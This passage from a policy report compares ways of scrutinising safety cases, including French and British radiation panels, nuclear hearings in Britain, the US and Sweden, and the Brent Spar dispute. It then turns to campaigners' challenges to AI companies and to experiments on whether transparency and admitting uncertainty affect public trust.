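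More than 50 experts eventually took part. They included staff from the plant's operator, COGEMA, and the electricity company EDF, along with state scientists and specialists from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. The critics included CRII-RAD and ACRO, two associations that monitor radioactivity, and members of the local commission that oversees information about the plant. ACRO had its own laboratory and joined all four working groups, which covered releases, measurements, models and doses.

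SFRP's *Présentation des travaux du Groupe Radioécologie Nord-Cotentin (GRNC)* (2002) lists the group's rules. Members did not have to reach a consensus, but they had to spell out their differences. Nothing was confidential, and members could talk to journalists as long as they did not announce results before the group had agreed on them.

The operators handed over their figures and the group redid the calculations. La Documentation française's *Note méthodologique sur l'impact des rejets de l'usine de retraitement*, the group's 1998 paper on method, explains how members checked the release records against the fuel. Everything in the spent fuel has to end up in the recovered products, the solid waste, the liquid or the air. Nearly all the krypton-85, a gas, goes into the air, but COGEMA's measurements of it were consistently lower than the amount calculated from the fuel, so the group preferred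 the calculated figure.

Another correction favoured the company. COGEMA had estimated its strontium-89 discharges by multiplying the volume of its liquid waste by the smallest concentration its instruments could detect. The fuel had cooled for at least five years, so the true amount was much lower. The group added 39 radioactive substances to COGEMA's list, more than half of the 75 it finally considered, but this barely changed the estimated total radioactivity released.

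Local knowledge also changed the calculation. An ACRO member pointed out that people in the area fertilised their fields with seaweed, which concentrates radioactive substances. The specialists thought the practice had almost died out, until a survey commissioned by COGEMA showed that 12% of local people still did it. Critics also objected to using data from the town of Cherbourg to describe rural diets, but when the members went through the survey results together they found little difference, and the sample near the plant included only one person with a baby. An EDF participant recalled that one critic admitted at the end of the meeting that he was surprised.

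The group published its estimates in 1999. They cover people under 25 in the canton around the plant from 1978 to 1996.

| Source of radiation | Estimated leukaemia cases |
|---|---|
| Natural | 0.619 |
| Medical | 0.203 |
| Weapons tests and Chernobyl | 0.012 |
| Local nuclear sites | 0.0014 |
| Total | 0.835 |

Doctors had recorded four cases where they would have expected about two. The group therefore said that the local sites seemed very unlikely to explain the excess. But below this joint conclusion it printed a reservation from some members, who felt unable to conclude that the releases were unlikely to have contributed because nobody had yet calculated the margin of error.

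In 2000 the ministers responded to the group's critics by giving it a second task, which was to calculate the uncertainty and to assess the plant's chemical releases, which CRII-RAD had said were missing. For the main part of the estimate, exposure to routine releases after birth, the original figure was 0.0009 cases. One method now gave a range of 0.001 to 0.0024, which suggests that the original was slightly low. When the analysts assumed the highest plausible value at every step, they got 0.027, still far below two extra cases.

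Ringeard, Rommens and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluation des impacts radiologique et chimique* that some members accepted the method but declined to endorse the results. ACRO, for instance, viewed the approach favourably on the whole but would not vouch for the risk figure. The group included these refusals in its own account of its work, so the members did not need to publish a rival report.

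The group had weaknesses too. The associations said more than once that they found the technical discussions hard to follow. According to SFRP (2005), some members could not repeat the calculations themselves because the program was too complicated for them to run. CRII-RAD's representative missed the last meetings on the 1998 paper and withheld his approval, and the association is not listed among the members for the second task. Although the group printed dissent, outside accounts could still simplify its findings. Areva's *Findings of the Nord Cotentin Radioecology Group*, a statement from the company that took over COGEMA, calls the conclusions clear and reports that "no link could be established" between the plant and the excess cases. Readers can compare that wording with the printed reservation.

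The French members also had an easier subject. They argued about releases, seaweed and diets, which people can measure, and accepted the international risk factors that Bramhall and Busby disputed. If the models were wrong by a factor of 300 for the local sites, the estimate of 0.0014 cases would rise to about 0.4. The French result therefore cannot settle the British argument, and the French rules might have worked less well on the British committee.

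### Choosing members and their task

COMARE objected that a minister had chosen CERRIE's members directly, and wanted future panels to follow the rules for public appointments more closely. It admitted that open advertisement may not suit a subject with few experts. Ministers also approved the French panel's members, so their involvement does not explain the difference between the two panels. The company under scrutiny had no veto in either country, which matters more than the ministers' role. With a veto, the operators at La Hague would have kept the associations out.

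A more serious problem in Britain was that two members judged their own theories, which the committee implicitly had to examine. Someone who has built a counter-case can instead appear as a witness, with the right to question the panel and answer its findings, while other critics sit on the panel. COMARE normally works this way. But a critic offered only a hearing may refuse to come, and the panel would then lose that critic's knowledge.

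A panel's task matters as much as its membership. Before CERRIE, COMARE's chairman had run a smaller exercise for the Food Standards Agency on estimating doses, with industry and environmental groups taking part. Its members had to state their disagreements clearly and identify the work that would resolve them. COMARE judged it very successful, and cheaper and quicker than CERRIE. CERRIE also had to seek consensus, which gave every member a reason to dispute each sentence.

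### Rules for recording dissent

A panel should settle these rules at its first meeting, before anyone knows who will need them:

- Any member may dissent in print, whatever the majority thinks of the argument.
- Each objection goes beside the paragraph it disputes. A longer statement, up to an agreed length, may follow the joint conclusion.
- The dissenter states whether the dispute is about facts, method or values and, for facts, what evidence would change their mind.
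- The majority answers statements that it believes to be false and does not delete them.
- Members may accept the method without endorsing the result.
- If the two sides cannot agree the wording by the deadline, the dissenter's latest draft goes in, within the length limit.

Under the last rule, the majority cannot exclude the dissent by prolonging the argument, and the dissenter has no reason to issue an ultimatum.

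The rule against deletion is the hardest to accept. CERRIE's majority believed that printing errors would breach its members' duty as scientists, and publication in an official report does lend false claims some authority. But the British claims reached the public anyway, in a separate book without the majority's answers, and a false claim does less harm when the correction is printed beside it.

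### Money, lawyers and deadlines

Critics need money for analysis, but separate budgets can produce rival studies. Green Audit and a university-based statistics unit both studied cancer deaths around the Bradwell nuclear power station in Essex, using data from the same national office, and reached conflicting conclusions. COMARE found errors in all three of Green Audit's reports that exaggerated the risk, and errors in the unit's first report that understated it. With correct figures there was no significant excess of cancer deaths. CERRIE recommended more joint analyses. A sponsor could pay for one in which both sides agree on the data and method before anyone sees the result, and keep a smaller sum for questions that only the critics want to study.

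A panel also needs its own lawyer. The environment department paid half of CERRIE's costs, so when its lawyers warned members about defamation, the dissenters could easily see the advice as censorship. Some of the legal risk may well have been real, because naming a statement's author does not by itself protect the publisher. An independent lawyer could read the dissent early and mark only the defamatory passages. The panel could then print the rest and show where it had made cuts. The sponsor should also promise at the start to cover members' legal costs, because some of CERRIE's members were worried about their employers.

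Panel members who dissent should submit their objections with the first full draft. CERRIE was still arguing about dissent when the rest of its report was nearly finished, and it ran out of time for its own study at Bradwell. The French group had nearly 300,000 measurements to process, but ministers needed results for a revision of the plant's permit in 1998. The group delivered its paper on method that year and finished the full report in 1999, which gave officials something to use without rushing the rest.

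In METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports and the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, the developers' staff answered questions or commented on drafts, but did not sit with the reviewers to write a joint verdict. A mixed panel on a frontier AI safety case would probably face both kinds of dispute. Its members could recount a developer's test logs together, as the French group did with the release records. But recounting the logs would not settle whether a model needs stealth to cause severe harm. That question is closer to the British dispute over risk models, and the panel would need its rules for dissent.

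## Challenge by campaign groups and the public

A mixed panel has room for only a few invited critics, so everyone else who doubts a safety case has to challenge it from outside. Suppose a patients' association wants the insulin pump's owner to add the remote alarm for people who live alone. The association needs access to the safety case, enough time to read it, and money to pay an engineer who can tell whether the tests support the claims. It also needs a forum in which to object, where someone has a duty to answer.

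Campaign groups often get access to a safety case without enough time to study it, or without any duty on the owner to answer their objections. An association that receives 900 pages three weeks before the decision has too little time to review them. If it finds a serious flaw and can only write to the owner, the owner can acknowledge the letter and proceed without addressing the flaw. The duty to answer is easy to overlook, because a company that publishes everything and invites comments looks open even if nobody reads the comments.

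Britain, the United States and Sweden have all given critics of nuclear projects a formal forum. Only Sweden also gave them money.

### Sizewell B

In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state electricity company for England and Wales, wanted to build Britain's first pressurised water reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. The government called a public inquiry under a lawyer, Sir Frank Layfield, to examine safety, waste and whether the country needed the station. According to The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*, it opened on 11 January 1983, sat for 340 days and closed on 7 March 1985. It heard 195 witnesses and received more than 4,000 letters of objection, according to the economist John Kay's *Meeting of closed minds*. Hansard (1986) also records some 5,000 documents.

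The inquiry relied mainly on cross-examination. Witnesses for the CEGB gave evidence and then took questions in public from people who wanted to prove them wrong. An engineer can reply to a written comment without addressing its point, but that is harder when the questioner is in the room and can ask again. Layfield also had his own counsel and expert assessors, so the questioning did not depend wholly on the objectors' skill. *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry*, a paper written while the inquiry was sitting, describes it as turning into something like a commission of investigation. The project's architect told the journalist Graham Ridout that he almost had to shout his evidence over about 60 women singing "We shall overcome" at the back of the hall.

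Objectors had asked for public money before the inquiry began. Hansard (1982) records that Layfield passed their arguments to Nigel Lawson, the energy secretary, and Hansard's *Sizewell reactor inquiry* records Lawson's refusal. By the end of February 1985, running the inquiry had cost the energy department about £517,000 and the CEGB about £1.8 million, according to Hansard (1985), and all the parties also paid their own costs. The length of the hearing was hardest on the side with less money, because the CEGB could keep lawyers and engineers in Suffolk for two years, while a campaign group that could afford an expert for only a week had to choose which part of the hearing to use them for. A detailed study of the inquiry later prompted The Independent's *Government should pay inquiry objectors* (1988).

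Layfield recommended approval. He thought a big accident with major loss of life extremely unlikely, according to the East Anglian Film Archive's *The CEGB Are Full Of Praise For The Decision To Go Ahead*. The government consented in March 1987, and the station opened in 1995. The objectors lost, but Layfield's report led to Britain's published limits on tolerable risk. Kay argues that the inquiry got the economics wrong, and that the station would not have made sense even if wholesale electricity had cost twice as much. If he is right, 340 days of questioning failed to expose a bad financial case. Cross-examination can miss such errors because witnesses can often defend the assumptions behind a wrong forecast.

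### Licensing hearings in the United States

In the United States, anyone whose interests may be affected by a nuclear licence has a legal right to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a hearing. People who join one are called intervenors. Petitioners normally have 60 days from the official notice to file, and they must show a personal stake, which for a reactor usually means living within about 50 miles of it.

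They must also submit at least one "contention", a specific objection that is backed by facts or expert opinion and shows a real dispute with the application. "The pump is unsafe" would fail this test, but "The hazard log omits allergy, although earlier pumps caused reactions, as these hospital records show" would probably pass. The rule is sensible because it screens out vague objections and makes critics produce something much like a well-stated defeater. But it requires them to do their most expert work in the first two months, before they have seen the owner's internal documents. Congress has also long barred the commission from paying intervenors' costs.

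A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions to admit and then hears them. The applicant and the commission's staff must answer them. In most cases the judges ask the questions and the parties can only suggest questions, so intervenors have less control than the objectors at Sizewell had. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to streamline its hearings, so some of these details may change.

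Intervenors have occasionally had a large effect. In 1972 and 1973 the commission's predecessor held 125 days of hearings on its rules for emergency cooling, which keeps a reactor's fuel from melting if the reactor loses water. Environmental groups, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, revealed that some of the agency's own experts doubted the rules. The agency then tightened them, partly by cutting the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the owner's checks on its contractors. The owner got the licence later that year, after reinspections and more hearings.

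### Sweden's fund for critics

Sweden's nuclear companies must pay into a state-run fund that covers the disposal of their waste. From 2005 to 2017, environmental groups could use this fund to scrutinise the plans for a spent-fuel repository, according to the Swedish parliamentary defence committee's report *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar*. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and other groups used the money to run a review office, MKG, which had two or three employees in Gothenburg. Local councils could also draw on the fund, and the two host municipalities could veto the project.

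The companies' joint waste firm, SKB, applied in 2011 to bury about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel in the bedrock at Forsmark, about 470 metres down. It would seal the fuel in 6,000 canisters, each with a copper shell five centimetres thick, and pack bentonite clay around them. The main safety report ran to about 900 pages and covered a million years. SKB had to show that the people most exposed would face a yearly risk of harm no higher than one in a million.

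Most of the argument was about corrosion of the copper canisters. According to textbooks, copper does not react with water once the oxygen has gone, and the oxygen in a sealed repository disappears fairly soon. Sulphide in the groundwater would then be the main threat, and SKB could estimate the damage by calculating how much sulphide could reach the canisters. In 1986 researchers in Stockholm reported an experiment in which copper did corrode in oxygen-free water. If that happened underground, the sulphide calculation would leave out part of the corrosion. Scientists have disputed the result ever since.

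Doubts came from research that the regulator commissioned and published, as well as from critics. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Corrosion of copper canister* (2012) argued that SKB's model was too simple and called for one that relied on experiments.

In an experiment of its own, SKB had buried heated copper tubes in clay around 2000 at its underground laboratory at Äspö. When it dug one up in 2006, after five years, it found "unexpectedly high corrosion", according to MKG's *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion*. SKB blamed oxygen that had leaked in. MKG replied that experiments like this run out of oxygen within weeks or months. For years it asked SKB to dig up another tube, but SKB refused.

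### Two opinions on one day

The repository needed approval under two laws. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority examined it under the nuclear law, and the Land and Environment Court examined it under the environmental code. Both then advised the government, which made the decision.

The court held hearings in Nacka and in both host municipalities in autumn 2017. Nacka District Court's *Statement of the Land and Environment Court* (2018) describes its method. The court collected the uncertainties found throughout the evidence, including the opponents' submissions and testimony, and removed those that SKB's safety analysis already covered. It then asked whether the remaining uncertainties, taken together, were large enough to put compliance with the risk limit in doubt.

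The court found too much uncertainty about the copper canister, but not about the clay or the bedrock. It listed five problems with the canister: corrosion in oxygen-free water, two kinds of localised corrosion caused by sulphide, embrittlement by hydrogen, and the effect of radiation on the localised corrosion and embrittlement. The court did not find that the copper would fail, and it was willing to accept some extra uncertainty because SKB's analysis showed a wide margin below the limit, but not this much. On 23 January 2018 it told the government that the repository was permissible only if SKB showed that it would be safe despite these uncertainties.

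The regulator endorsed the application the same day. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had also found it well substantiated on the whole, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *International peer review of repository application*.

The regulator and the court disagreed partly because they applied different legal tests. Under the nuclear law, SKB must submit a new safety report before each stage, so the regulator asked whether the repository had the potential to meet the requirements. Under the environmental code, the court had to decide on the evidence available at the time, and it refused to count research that SKB promised to do later. A reviewer of an AI safety case could also have to choose between judging a problem "probably fixable before launch" and judging safety "not shown".

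The court had written "permissible if", followed by a condition, but each side then simplified the result. Campaigners at MKG announced in *The Swedish Environmental Court's no to the final repository* that the court had said no. The industry's news service, World Nuclear News, described both opinions as positive in *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*.

### The government's approval

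SKB stood by its conclusions, but its safety analyst Allan Hedin conceded that the company had evidently not fully answered the court on every point. In SKB's *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister*, he said most of the material the court wanted was ready or already planned. SKB submitted the material in spring 2019.

The regulator asked three outside groups to examine the new material. One was very critical, according to MKG's *Distinguished copper researchers critical in a report ordered by SSM*, but the regulator concluded that the material strengthened its earlier view. SKB dug up two more of the Äspö test packages in 2019, after 20 years, and Hicks, Baldwin and Scully (2021) reviewed that work. Hicks and Scully had also reviewed SKB's 2019 material, in *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information*, so the regulator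 was drawing on a small pool of experts. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority reports in *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel* that the Äspö results matched earlier ones and the conventional understanding of copper.

The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, on condition that the regulator review it step by step. It said that more research was needed but that the remaining technical questions did not prevent approval. The Government of Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022) adds that SKB must hold yearly meetings with the municipalities, government agencies and environmental organisations.

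The campaigners called the decision irresponsible. In MKG's *The Swedish Government disregards the opinion of the Environmental Court*, they argued that SKB had only repeated old positions and that leaks could begin within 1,000 years. They also noted that the opposition had threatened the environment minister with a vote of no confidence. The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the approval in May 2023, according to MKG's *News and events*. The environmental court later granted the permit, and taz's *Schweden schwört auf Kupferkapseln* reports that construction began in 2025.

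### What the Swedish critics changed

The campaign groups helped to put five specific doubts about the repository into a court's opinion, and SKB had to answer these before the government decided. SKB also dug up the test packages MKG had been asking for. The groups did not stop the repository or get the copper replaced. Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, who work for the regulator, write that the main concerns raised in the hearings and consultations were about the canisters, and argue that a regulator should take such views into account.

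Some of this might have happened anyway, since SKB was already studying several of the problems for its next safety report. The critics' clearest achievement was to get the answers sooner, so that ministers had them before approving the project.

Whether the copper will last is still unresolved. Finland, which uses the same method, gave its repository an operating licence in October 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Betriebsgenehmigung für unterirdisches Endlager für Atommüll* (2026). A second country's authorities have therefore found the evidence sufficient, but nobody can observe a canister for 100,000 years to confirm it.

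Environmental groups lost their public funding before the review was finished. The fund stopped paying them in 2017 because the law covered only the choice of site, and a state grant replaced that money until 2023. An official memorandum proposed restoring the support. The Swedish government declined, arguing in *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2023) that the process had entered a more technical stage and that the municipalities could keep the public informed. MKG closed its office on 31 December 2023. Environmental groups still have a right to yearly meetings with SKB, but MKG no longer has staff to prepare for them.

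SKB and another nuclear company had questioned whether anyone except the regulator should review safety reports at this stage, given the technical knowledge required. The court's opinion is a good answer to that doubt. Outside scientists had the knowledge, and the funding gave campaigners time to find them and present their work.

| | Sizewell B inquiry | US licensing hearing | Swedish review |
|---|---|---|---|
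| Entry | Open to objectors | Personal stake and a supported contention | Open to groups, researchers and the public |
| Testing of evidence | Cross-examination by the parties | Questions mostly from judges | Court compares all sides' evidence |
| Objectors' costs | Their own | Their own | Grants until 2023 |
| Who had to answer | The CEGB's witnesses | Applicant and regulator's staff | SKB |
| Who decided | Government | Board, then commissioners | Government, after two opinions |

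Canada also pays participants. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is offering up to $200,000 for people to take part in one 2026 case, the renewal of a decommissioning licence.

### Brent Spar and the critics' own figures

Campaigners' factual claims also need checking. The Brent Spar was a floating oil store in the North Sea that Shell no longer needed. In 1995 the company planned, with the British government's approval, to sink it in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it at the end of April. Drivers in Germany and elsewhere boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and on 20 June Shell abandoned the plan.

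Days before Shell gave way, Greenpeace had claimed that about 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board. Shell's own estimate was around 100 tonnes of oily sludge. In September Greenpeace apologised to Shell. Its activists had sampled a pipe leading into the storage tanks rather than the tanks. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian inspection company, later estimated the oil at roughly 75 to 100 tonnes, so Greenpeace's figure was more than 50 times too high.

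The false figure of 5,500 tonnes probably did not decide the matter, because the boycott was already well under way. Greenpeace also argued that companies should not use the sea as a dump, and that argument did not depend on the figure. In 1998 governments around the north-east Atlantic banned the disposal of most disused oil installations at sea. In an objections log, the 5,500-tonne claim would be marked "refuted", while the objection to dumping would stand until a named person accepted or overruled it.

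The error lasted for more than two months because nobody outside the dispute had checked the sample. A campaign group that publishes a startling measurement could send its method and raw data to the owner and an independent laboratory at the same time. An organiser could make that a condition of entering the figure in the log. The same rule should apply to the owner, since Shell's figure was also an interested party's estimate until an outsider checked it. Corrections should be as prominent as the original claim, and Greenpeace did at least correct its error publicly.

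### Campaigners and AI companies

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the Sizewell inquiry or the Swedish court. Campaigners mostly work from what companies publish, and they make their case through scorecards, the press and letters.

Scorecards turn published documents into grades that non-experts can compare. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can tell. Alaga and colleagues warn that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that the rubric weights all seven equally although some probably matter more than others.

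The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In its summer 2025 edition, no company scored above C+ overall or above D for its plans to control AI as capable as people. A panel of outside experts set the grades, using public documents and a questionnaire that some companies did not return. Google DeepMind answered that the index left out much of its safety work. That may be true, but only the company can fix it, by publishing the work or showing it to an auditor. The institute also has a position of its own, although it publishes the evidence behind the grades.

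The protest group PauseAI made a narrower complaint in an open letter, which 60 British parliamentarians signed in August 2025. It accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the safety report that usually accompanies a model, and published a short one only weeks later. Anyone could check these dates, and nobody disputed them. Google had called the March version experimental, and replied to the letter that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers. The dispute was therefore over whether an experimental release counts as a release, and the Seoul commitments did not appoint anyone to decide that.

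In February 2026 The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group based its claim on OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, and the group read the company's Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was unclear, but read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

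An owner who interprets its own ambiguous rule after the event will usually find that it complied. The complaint at least concerned a subject on which California's attorney general can sue, although the law doesn't entitle complainants to a reply. In 2025 OpenAI had already subpoenaed The Midas Project and several other critical non-profits during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding them, and the groups called the subpoenas intimidation.

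Other letters allege no breach. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This is an objection about values, so a company could accept it or give reasons for overruling it, but no company is obliged to do either.

### Objections to public challenge

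Campaigners choose evidence to suit their cause, as critics complain, but so do owners. The Swedish court dealt with this by considering both sides' evidence together and asking what the owner's analysis had left out. This approach works even if every witness is partisan.

Another objection to outside challenge is that critics use procedure to cause delay. Some do so openly. When the Swedish court gave its opinion, the anti-nuclear site nonuclear.se counted the delay of at least a year as a victory. But an objection meant to cause delay can still be correct, and some delays do more harm than others. Sweden's spent fuel was already in interim storage, which the industry thought could safely continue for a century or more. At Sizewell, the hearings took 26 months, and Layfield then needed another 21 to deliver most of his report, so objectors were responsible for only part of the wait. An AI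 company that releases a model every few months could not wait that long for either. A short, funded hearing with a fixed deadline, on the claims the safety case most depends on, would suit it better.

Critics complain that officials consult the public on decisions they have already made. The Swedish government received tens of thousands of pages and approved the project, but it also sent the case back for more evidence on the canister, so consultation had some effect. An organiser can guard against token consultation by publishing, before the final decision, how each objection changed the case.

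Machine-written comments are a newer problem. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them, and a single student had generated more than seven million. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used an early language model, far weaker than today's, to write about 1,000 comments on a health proposal in Idaho, and volunteers could not reliably tell them from human ones.

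Floods of comments do the most damage when officials count them. If the log records distinct arguments, a thousand comments making the same objection about allergies become one entry, and it does not matter who or what wrote them. Software can help group the duplicates if people check samples of what it discards. An organiser who wants to know how many people hold a view should survey a random sample.

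Each of these problems can come from either side:

| Problem | Signs among critics | Signs on the owner's side |
|---|---|---|
| Selective evidence | One startling figure, with no method or raw data | Only favourable tests appear in the case |
| Delay | Late objections that were possible at the start; no answer to "what would satisfy you?" | Documents arrive just before the deadline |
| Ritual | Standard letters that ask for nothing specific | Contracts signed before comments close; no text changes |
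| Machine-written floods | Bursts of reworded copies from people nobody can trace | Paid comments under ordinary people's names |

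## Whether openness raises public trust

Owners and officials often justify publishing a safety case, or consulting its critics, by saying that openness builds public trust. In most experiments, openness has had small effects on trust, and in several it has lowered trust. More trust is also a doubtful goal.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues that the aim should be "more trust in the trustworthy" and less in everyone else, rather than more trust in general. Her example is the American financier Bernie Madoff, whose clients trusted him too much. He conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017, *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*).

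Trust is an attitude people have towards an owner, while trustworthiness is the owner's competence and honesty in a particular matter, and either can exist without the other. O'Neill and Bardrick want people to look at trustworthiness in specific matters, which suits safety cases well. A patient might reasonably trust the insulin pump's maker to report its dose tests honestly, but not to decide how many deaths among people who live alone are acceptable.

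Publishing a safety case can make its owner more trustworthy even if the public never notices. Engineers who expect strangers to read the hazard log have a reason to check it again. If a nurse points out that a pump's log omits allergies and the owner then tests the materials, the pump is safer even for patients who have never heard of the log.

The effect of publishing a safety case on public trust should depend on what the case contains. If the case is poor, publication ought to reduce trust, and an organiser who had promised to raise trust would have to count that as a failure. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies the same point to reviewers, arguing that audits are not worth having if they encourage people to trust the untrustworthy.

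Distrust can also do harm. A patient who refuses a safe pump goes on injecting by hand and may get the dose wrong. Organisers of independent scrutiny therefore have to consider both misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion, and a single figure for "public trust" does not measure either one.

### What three theories predict

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He attributed conflicts over risk less to public ignorance than to the way democracy, together with technological and social change, steadily erodes trust. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news affected trust more than good news did.

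If Slovic is right, a frank safety case is a poor way to win people over. If it reported 300 passed tests and four unresolved doubts, readers would remember the doubts. But people also interpret new information according to what they already think. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry persisted and influenced their response to news. Committed supporters and opponents of the pump may therefore both become more certain of their views after reading the same document, and only undecided readers would change their views much.

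A second theory is that people trust those who seem to share their values. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* tested it in a survey of students in Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Its model, in which shared values lead to trust and trust makes the benefits look larger and the risks smaller, fitted the answers very well. The theory predicts that the patient who lives alone will care less about the dose tests than about the sentence saying that the owner judges risk across all users together. Reading that sentence will lower her trust in the owner and raise the trust of people who think this way of judging risk is fair. Publishing value judgements would then divide the public without necessarily changing the average level of trust.

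Surveys like these cannot establish cause and effect. People who already like sweeteners, for example, may assume that the makers think as they do. Siegrist, one of the theory's main proponents, concedes in the review *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021) that most studies in the field have this weakness, and adds that trust matters more for some hazards and groups than for others.

The third theory, from social psychologists such as Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, concerns fair procedure. People accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they had a chance to speak and the authority treated them even-handedly and with respect. If this is right, publication alone should achieve little, because reading a document doesn't give anyone a say. The objections log should do better. The patient might accept the refusal of her remote alarm if a named person had answered her and given reasons.

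People judge a procedure partly by its result. When political scientists in Sweden varied both, people who got the decision they wanted thought the procedure fairer, and the result affected their willingness to accept a policy more than the procedure did. People who lose a dispute over a safety case may therefore be hard to reconcile to the decision, whatever the procedure.

### Experiments on government disclosure

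Most of the direct evidence comes from studies of governments. *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 381 students in all, and three in South Korea, with 279. Dutch students read a website about a local policy on air pollution, and Korean students read one about a national policy on identity theft. Control groups saw no website. All the students then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

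In the experiment most similar to publishing a safety case, students saw complete information about how officials had reached a decision. Dutch students' ratings of the government did not change significantly, but Korean students' rating of its competence fell by 0.93 points, a large drop on a scale of this length. Balanced information about the policy's good and bad sides lowered the Korean competence rating by 0.4. News of poor results lowered it by 1.06, while news of good results did not raise it, which is the asymmetry Slovic described. Disclosure did not significantly change how honest people in either country thought the government was, although openness is supposed to demonstrate honesty.

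Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that Koreans, who are more accepting of hierarchy, were more disappointed to see that their government was fallible. That may be so, but the experiments in the two countries also covered different topics and levels of government, and people in one country had lived with a free press for longer. Several comparisons involved only about 50 or 60 students. Because the control groups saw nothing, the experiments can't separate the effect of openness from that of reading about a difficult problem.

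Other experiments had similar results. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) tested whether people value the right to see documents even if the documents disappoint them. American adults who were told about the country's freedom of information law or open government data mostly trusted government agencies about as much as those who were not told, and sometimes slightly less. In an experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, ratings of competence changed mainly among people who trusted government and knew little about the issue, and ratings of benevolence mainly among people who knew little and had little trust in government. Well-informed citizens hardly reacted.

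In *Transparency actually*, the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht distinguished actual from perceived openness in an experiment with 1,099 people. Participants who believed that a decision had been made openly judged the procedure fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome. But that belief depended mostly on cues, such as a statement from an outside source that the process was open. Actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance.

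The best evidence that openness raises trust, contrary to the less favourable experiments, is *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), which pooled 436 results from 49 studies. The average effect of transparency on trust in government was positive and statistically significant but, at 0.13, small by the usual conventions. It was weaker when governments disclosed information by computer and when they disclosed how they made decisions, and an owner who puts a safety case online does both.

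The experiments measured whether trust rose or fell, not whether the government deserved it, so they don't show that the public reacted wrongly. If the Korean students had overestimated how well their government prevented identity theft, the drop in trust made their judgement more accurate.

### Admitting uncertainty

Many experts fear that people will stop listening to anyone who admits doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

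In the first experiment, some readers learned that an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All the readers then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

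The table combines the four online experiments. The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The table also gives the percentage of readers not shown the uncertainty who would be more trusting than the average reader who was shown it, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. If showing the uncertainty had no effect, this would be 50%.

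| | Uncertainty as a range | Uncertainty in words only |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | *d* = −0.15; less trusting than 56% | *d* = −0.55; less trusting than 71% |
| Trust in the source | *d* = −0.03; less trusting than 51% | *d* = −0.21; less trusting than 58% |

Giving a range barely reduced readers' trust in the source. A vague admission of uncertainty reduced it more, perhaps because readers could not tell how much doubt it covered. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty, so it did not work as a disclosure.

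The result also held in the fourth experiment, on the contested subject of migration from the European Union. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less throughout, but they reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did. On the BBC site, readers of a real article saw unemployment as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with the range 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later paper reporting two studies, again found that unquantified admissions of uncertainty lowered trust in the information more than ranges did, and advises against replacing a known range with a general statement.

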